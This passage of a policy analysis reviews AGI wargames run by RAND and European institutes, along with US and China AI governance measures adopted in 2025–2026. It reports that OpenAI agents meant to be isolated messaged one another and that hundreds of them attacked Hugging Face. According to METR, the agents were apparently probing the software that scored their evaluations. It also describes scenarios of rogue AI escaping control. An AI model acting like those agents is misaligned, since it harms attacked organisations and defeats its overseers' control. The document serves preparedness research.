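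All four groups wanted to switch off infected machines without shutting down everything else, but they doubted that the government could do it. Officials would need to know where the machines were and get help from the companies that made and operated them, some of which were foreign. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, in case the attacker had compromised the software. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights, which seem justified, because a hostile government or a hacker might also use the switches.

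Every group also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, ways to counterattack, and a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI. The proposed counterattacks ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Two groups discussed how to communicate with the public, but their members could not agree on whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines.

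Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks needed to organise a response. This may have been the most useful observation, because most of the other proposals require people to communicate. The number of groups that raise an idea is therefore a poor measure of its importance.

Many players also thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as widely as they had in the second turn. If they are right, a plan that starts at that point would be much less useful than one that starts when a company first loses control of a few agents.

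### Cyber Surprise

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report, describes six sessions of the Cyber Surprise exercise in 2025. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO that can find and repair software flaws. American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telephone companies, and Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing, but the attacker could also be an AI that has escaped its operators' control, or someone taking advantage of the confusion.

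Many players wanted to escalate and suggested sabotaging the Chinese system, using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, or stealing the model. But they lacked reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do, and even about how far comparable American models had progressed.

In the argument about using sabotage to keep the peace, the players' readiness to attack a rival's system supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that states would act if they felt threatened. But the players were ready to attack without understanding the system or being sure who controlled it, which supports Mazarr's warning that a misunderstanding could start a war. Both points are tentative, since people in a two-hour game face no retaliation and may be bolder than real officials.

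Cyber Surprise also shows why a plan for the first few days matters. If LING MAO had escaped its operators' control, Washington would need China's help to stop it, which an American attack might make impossible to get. A plan could require officials to protect banks and telephone networks immediately, and it could set a standard of evidence for any action against China.

### Societal Warfare

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China runs an online influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about losing their jobs to AI and their fears about AI safety. The campaign later escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

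The players struggled to identify who was behind events in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. They thought the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough. State and local officials could face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND recommends rapid attribution, clearer legal authorities, designated leaders for campaigns that cross state lines, and joint attribution with allies.

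RAND also reports that players concluded hostile messages succeeded because their targets already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. That may be true, but RAND's scenario had China exploiting existing grievances, so the game could hardly have shown anything else. The recommendation to treat public trust as a national-security priority therefore needs evidence from surveys or real influence campaigns. The findings on attribution are more informative because they come from what the players found difficult.

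### Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society

Of the exercises, the economic games produced the recommendation closest to a contingency plan. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* combines 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026, using two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". The players, from the United States, Europe and Asia, included business leaders, civil-society leaders and former officials.

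In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining programmes and unemployment systems could respond. Governments rely heavily on taxing wages, so tax revenue would fall just as demand for public spending rose. Players also feared that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist government oversight. They struggled to choose between adopting AI quickly to keep up with China and adopting it slowly to limit unrest at home.

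RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and having legislators authorise emergency fiscal tools in advance, to take effect when job losses pass a set threshold. This proposal includes a trigger and a legal authority, and implies the resources needed. It still needs a figure for the threshold, an agency to run the payments and a rule for ending them. For example, a government could automatically extend unemployment benefits when office employment fell by 5 percent in six months, and end the extension once office employment had recovered for two consecutive quarters.

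Automatic action is less risky here than in a military crisis. If job losses passed the threshold for reasons unrelated to AI, the government would spend money on unemployed people who probably needed it anyway. The fiscal tools are therefore a reasonable candidate for a low-regret action, although a badly chosen threshold could make them expensive.

RAND also calls for playbooks for dealing with dominant AI companies, with measures ranging from information sharing to emergency intervention. These would be harder to prepare, since a power to intervene in companies is open to abuse and the companies would probably challenge it in court.

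### What the players asked for

Two other sets of exercises help show which requests depend on the scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

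*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Fifteen to 20 officials played cabinet ministers whose government had publicly backed a model called FlowGPT, which criminals were now using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the ministers lost their influence over FlowGPT's developer.

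The table compares the main needs the players raised. A dash means RAND or the newsletter does not list the need among the main findings.

| Exercise | Understanding AI | Attribution | Authority and planning | Work with other countries | Particular to the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Rapid analysis of models | Yes | Detailed response plan | Back channel to China | Shutting down and attacking infected systems |
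| Cyber Surprise | Intelligence on Chinese and American models | Unresolved in the game | Playbooks for infrastructure and the economy | Coordination with allies | Sabotaging or stealing a rival's AI |
| Societal Warfare | Visibility into AI development | Yes | Clear authorities and leaders | Joint attribution with allies | Public trust |
| Economic games | Independent evaluation of models | – | Fiscal tools authorised in advance | Coordination on tax and trade | Support for displaced workers |
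| Viral Uplift | Monitoring of proliferation | – | Thresholds for escalation and deterrence | – | Disease surveillance |
| European sessions | Independent evaluation of models | – | Thresholds for escalation | Frameworks that can start quickly | A state-backed AI company |

In every set, players wanted to know more about what AI systems could do and to agree on some authorities, thresholds or responses before the crisis. Five of the six sets also produced a call for international cooperation. Attribution was a main concern only when players didn't know who had carried out an attack. It is less useful when a model's developer is known, as in the European sessions, or when companies are openly replacing workers.

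The requests that recur across scenarios also differ in what they involve. An analyst who can measure how well a model writes code may be unable to trace a virus, and a treaty on taxing AI would not help stop a cyberattack. Evaluating models is the easiest request to act on without choosing a scenario, because the same specialists could do much of the work in several of them. Policy towards China is the hardest, because a back channel is essential in Robot Insurgency but would connect Washington with the attacker in Societal Warfare. Even there, it might help prevent escalation.

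The European sessions provide the clearest evidence that lacking a plan slows the response to a crisis. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. They also had no baseline assessment of which systems were most exposed, so they could not decide which to protect first. They found that giving specific, practical advice to the people most at risk was more useful than issuing broad public warnings or saying nothing.

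Some of the requests have little to do with AGI. In a different wargame, RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026), emergency managers and infrastructure operators respond to disruption at home during a war with China. The lessons include the need for playbooks that connect local action to national plans, and the need to clarify the legal authority for federal action in advance. Because the same needs appear in a game without AGI, they are probably worth meeting no matter when AGI arrives. Players also learned that a response has to last longer than the short disasters current systems are built for. The two-hour AGI exercises could easily miss this problem.

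### Limits of the exercises

The players in the Robot Insurgency exercises were unrepresentative of officials as a whole. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND looked for officials whose agencies dealt with AI or national security, and also invited people who had shown an interest in AI or whom its experts recommended. Officials who consider AGI a distraction were probably less likely to come.

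Players in a two-hour exercise have time to notice that nobody knows how to disconnect a power station, but not to work out how to do it. They also don't have to fund their proposals or persuade a reluctant agency, so they can ask for more of everything without giving anything up.

Notetakers look for playbooks and capabilities the government lacks, so nearly every exercise will find some of both. Every scenario is an acute crisis, and none tests what players would do if an alarm proved false or AI progress stalled. The exercises therefore can't show how often a plan would be wasted or do harm.

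RAND writes the scenarios, runs the games, takes the notes and draws the conclusions, and Gregory Smith co-wrote the reports on Robot Insurgency, Societal Warfare, Viral Uplift and Two Moonshots. Agreement between the reports is therefore not independent confirmation. The European sessions are somewhat more independent because other institutes helped develop them.

Also, no published run has compared players who have a prepared plan with players who don't, so it is unclear whether a plan improves the response. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players could receive draft playbooks to criticise, or a version of the scenario in which the government can already trace attacks quickly. RAND could also give the plan to a randomly chosen half of the groups. Judges who didn't know which groups had it could then compare how long each group took to decide and how many important steps it missed.

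Girven describes the purpose of the exercises as preparedness, and RAND's researchers do not present them as forecasts. The exercises are useful for preparedness because even one can reveal a flaw in a plan, as a fire drill can reveal a locked exit. Repeating them many times still can't show how likely a crisis is.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test

The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, resembled Robot Insurgency on a much smaller scale. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and press coverage by Fortune and Axios give the main dates:

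- 11–13 July: the agents attacked.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- 20 July: OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.
- 18 August: OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models.
- 26 August: OpenAI, METR and Redwood, a research group, published reports on the attack.

According to METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

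Companies and outside researchers led this response. Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI identified its agents and tried to contain them, and METR and Redwood investigated. The dates alone don't show whether anyone followed a plan written beforehand. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company would change its rules after the attack, which suggests the old ones were inadequate.

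The July attack supports what the players said about attribution. OpenAI reached its finding seven days after the attack ended, and the players in Robot Insurgency have to wait about as long for an answer. If the attack had killed people, the president might have had to decide that week how to treat China without knowing that an American company's agents were responsible.

It also supports their view that the government would depend on companies for information. Smith and colleagues' players expected to need help from AI laboratories and the owners of affected networks. The European officials worried about relying on a developer's own account of its model. In July, OpenAI identified the agents but had also lost control of them, so it had an interest in how the public understood the attack. The outside investigations reduced this problem, but they came more than five weeks after OpenAI's finding.

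The agents' motives took just as long to establish in public. METR examined the real agents' reasoning and messages and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the software that scored their evaluation worked. In Robot Insurgency the agents never communicate, so players had to guess what they wanted and asked for a way to analyse their psychology. A simple way to prepare is therefore to require companies to keep records of agents' reasoning and messages, and to protect those records from deletion at the start of an incident.

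The attack did not test most of the emergency measures that players wanted. It provides no evidence about whether a government could shut down dangerous robots, restore hospitals from backups, prevent a panic or coordinate with Beijing. Attribution was also unusually easy, because the agents belonged to a large company that investigated and admitted responsibility, which a criminal running an open-weight model on rented computers would not do.

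The exercises could have prepared officials better for the role of companies. In Robot Insurgency, everyone plays a member of the government, so nobody has to decide when an AI company should tell the authorities that its own agents may be responsible. Adding roles for the heads of an AI laboratory and of the company under attack would make the game more like what happened in July.

As a first step after a major cyberattack, a contingency plan could have the government ask every leading AI developer to search its agents' logs for contact with the victim and report back within 24 hours. This would take little effort and be useful whoever was responsible, because even a negative answer narrows the list of suspects. In July, it might have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's finding. It would not have helped with the Medicare intrusion a month earlier, because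 nobody had noticed it.

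## What governments have adopted

Since December 2025, the United States has adopted versions of several measures the policy institutes recommended. Congress passed the firmest of them before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of what President Trump added that autumn is voluntary or still lacks details.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

The U.S. defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, signed into law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The idea came from *S. 2604* (2025), Senator Mike Rounds's bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Although Congress dropped AGI from the name, the committee's mandate still covers it. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the senior defence officials on the committee must forecast AI development, assess adversaries'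 progress, write policies to reduce the risks, and plan for systems such as AGI.

The committee had to exist by 1 April 2026, must meet every quarter and must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to the entry *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. On that schedule it should have met two or three times by December, but it is unclear whether it has met at all. The report will go to a new Congress, with Democrats controlling both chambers after November's elections.

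This committee matches the advice for planners more closely than anything else the US government has adopted, because it has to study how and when AGI might arrive and what rivals are doing about it. But it can only prepare the armed forces, while the Federation of American Scientists wanted war games and contingency plans for the whole government.

The same act covers two other recurring recommendations. Section 1533 sets up a team to assess the Pentagon's AI models. The team must write common rules for performance, testing and security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states.

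The assessment team gives the government some ability to test AI itself, but the team covers systems the Pentagon develops or buys. A company could train a dangerous model and keep it for internal use without the team seeing it. The team also has until 2028 to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems, which would be too late if Lifland and colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027.

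Congress wanted to promote the use of AI as well as prepare for its dangers. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, who analysed the act for the Institute for Law & AI, count nearly two dozen provisions on AI and say that many of them aim to speed up its adoption.

### The accord and the order of 29 September

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Most accounts list six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds Amazon and Microsoft. Each company promised to:

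- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- bring in an independent auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the findings and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord's audits are fairly close to the outside audits that Kapoor, Narayanan and their opponents jointly called for, but the findings go to the company's own board. None of the four promises requires a company to tell the government anything. RedState's columnist, who spent 30 years in regulated industries, points out that the accord also sets no common standard for the auditors. One company's auditor could therefore pass a model that another's would fail.

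On the same day, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), concludes that the order changes very little for now, since it alters no statute and places no duties on companies. The order does give the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition, but it does not specify whether the proposal will be public.

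The Federation's first recommendation was to define advanced AI by what it can do. The order instead applies the name "Super Intelligence" to everything the law already calls AI, at least until Congress adopts a new definition. A program that sorts benefit claims and a system that could carry out AI research on its own now have the same official name. Planners who want to write a trigger for superintelligence in the usual sense will need another term.

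### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

The group resembles the coordination hub that the Federation proposed. Its leader comes from intelligence, as the Federation's comparison with the National Counterterrorism Center might suggest. Trump's announcement gave the group no timeline and did not explain what authority it would have, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord. All four members already have demanding jobs, so the group's work will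 depend heavily on whether they get a permanent staff.

The group may go further than the accord. Kupor said on 12 October that it was considering how officials could check companies' safety claims for themselves. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He also said developers must notify the government when problems arise. If these ideas became rules, they would fill two of the accord's largest gaps. Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation by early October but softened that position in November.

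### The channel with China

At their summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said on 25 September that the next exchange would happen "by November 2026". China's version, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also quotes, says it will happen in November.

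Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who helped create the dialogue, had said that the meeting would advance it and that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing models before release. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a session of its own. Afterwards Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI carry out "major military actions" autonomously. Trump promised "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

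The military pledge is consistent with Kapoor and colleagues' view that nobody should give current AI autonomous control of nuclear weapons. The pledge's value depends on what counts as "major", which Bessent did not explain. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general. In it, Xi says the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026).

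The incident channel is the back channel that players in every run of Robot Insurgency wanted. But as of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He is right about the order, because a hotline between governments is no use until one of them knows what has happened, and OpenAI took 12 weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion. The accord also weakens the channel by leaving out reports to the government.

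### What is still missing

The table matches each measure with the advice it resembles.

| Measure | Advice it resembles | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Signposts and contingency planning | Law | Covers only the armed forces |
| Pentagon assessment team | Government testing | Law | Doesn't cover models that companies keep to themselves |
| Security guidance from the National Security Agency | Protecting model weights | Law | Guidance still depends on companies following it |
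| White House accord | Outside audits | Voluntary | No common standard and no reports to the government |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordination hub | Announced by the president | No stated authority or timeline |
| US-China channel | Crisis communication | Agreed by both governments | No public thresholds or procedures |
| November rule on chips | Tighter export controls | Interim rule | China can still buy some advanced chips under licence |

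The Commerce Department's November rule restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The department issued it three days before Trump met Xi, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The timing illustrates the problem with Amodei's proposals to seek Beijing's cooperation on safety while limiting its access to chips.

The most important gap is the lack of a general duty to report incidents. The channel with China depends on such a duty, and the coordinating body would have little to coordinate without it. The FRONTIER Act would create one, but it was still a bill when Fist and colleagues wrote about it. The government has also not published thresholds that would trigger a review. It may have secret contingency plans for losing control of an AI system, but hospitals and power companies can't rehearse plans that are kept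 from them.

Britain and Canada started earlier on one of the recurring measures, government testing of AI. Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, and Canada launched an AI safety institute the following year. Both governments have taken part in scenario work, but neither the British scenarios nor the Ottawa report identifies a law or budget that resulted from that work. These cases mainly suggest that a government can start testing AI before agreeing on a strategy for AGI.

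### Why governments didn't act earlier

Some of these measures came earlier than the news of autumn 2026 suggests. This partly explains why the government seemed to take so long to adopt them, which would be odd if they really were no-regret. Rounds proposed his committee in July 2025, and in May 2026 China confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with the United States, as the South China Morning Post reported in *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

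Officials have given few reasons for the remaining delay, and the most common is competition. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital officer, called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament" in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, and Kupor argued that adversaries would carry on regardless. But hiring evaluators and writing emergency plans would not slow American companies, so these arguments against slowing down don't explain why a government would put off either one.

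Trump's objection about cost may explain his opposition to binding rules, but it also can't explain a shortage of testers. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Fist and colleagues want at least $84 million a year for the government's main testing centre, which is less than 0.01% of one trillion dollars.

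Disbelief better explains the White House's delay. Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax", and an official who thinks a danger is imaginary will regret any money or attention spent on it. His language had changed by 20 November, when he told reporters that the technology "may be too super". But Congress had created the steering committee while he was in office, so his scepticism was not enough to block everything.

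The evidence on bureaucratic rivalry concerns chips. According to the Bloomberg report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for not blacklisting a company suspected of smuggling, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the department's November rule. Bessent denied that the cabinet was divided and said everyone was committed to following the president's instructions. If accurate, the report is a bad sign for Fist and colleagues' plan to make Commerce the lead agency on frontier AI. It doesn't show that rivalry delayed testing or emergency planning.

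Industry resistance is also hard to establish. Some AI executives were publicly asking Washington for regulation when Trump ruled it out, but Nvidia's former chief executive favoured selling chips to China, which would have benefited the company. Companies seem to resist particular measures that would hurt their business, and a testing centre hurts few of them.

A measure can also fail without strong opposition. Basumallik and colleagues describe the annual defence act as one of the few bills that Congress has to pass, so it carries many smaller proposals that might never get a vote of their own. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it helped keep the assessment team in the act during the final negotiations between the House and Senate. Advocacy groups have reason to exaggerate their influence, but if the claim is true, even a cheap and fairly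 uncontroversial measure in a must-pass bill needed someone to defend it.

The delay shows that "no-regret" leaves out the time and political effort it takes to get a measure adopted. Officials care about this because a senator who spends a month on an AI committee has a month less for other work. The delay does not prove that the measures were a bad idea.

### Scenarios or incidents

The steering committee and the assessment team became law months before the incidents of summer 2026, so they can't be a response to those incidents. Scenario work could have influenced them, since Mitre presented RAND's five problems to a Senate subcommittee in 2025, the year Rounds introduced his bill. But the timing alone is weak evidence, and the published analyses of the act do not credit any scenario or exercise. RAND's *The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says the center's simulations are meant to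 prepare policymakers and others for disruption, but does not claim that they led to any law.

The case that the incidents prompted government action is stronger for the measures of September and October. The accord's promise that models will not hack into systems "in unintended ways" covers what OpenAI's agents had done in July, and few people would have included it in a short list of promises a year earlier. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) says the Super Intelligence Force came "in the wake of" AI agents going rogue and trying to hack into federal databases. But that is CNN's description of the timing, and Trump said he had formed the group following the accord.

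Public opinion may have mattered as much. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, the new name was meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. The newspaper cites a poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Fist and colleagues had warned that this kind of backlash might push governments into badly designed measures, such as broad bans on data centres, and gave this as a reason to prepare early.

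The May agreement with China came before the attack on Hugging Face, at a time when both governments were worried about terrorists and criminals misusing AI. The incident channel followed in September, after the attack. Bessent described the purpose of the dialogue in November as guarding against shared risks and preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). RAND's players had worried about the same kind of misunderstanding, but Bessent did not cite them or the attack as the reason for the talks.
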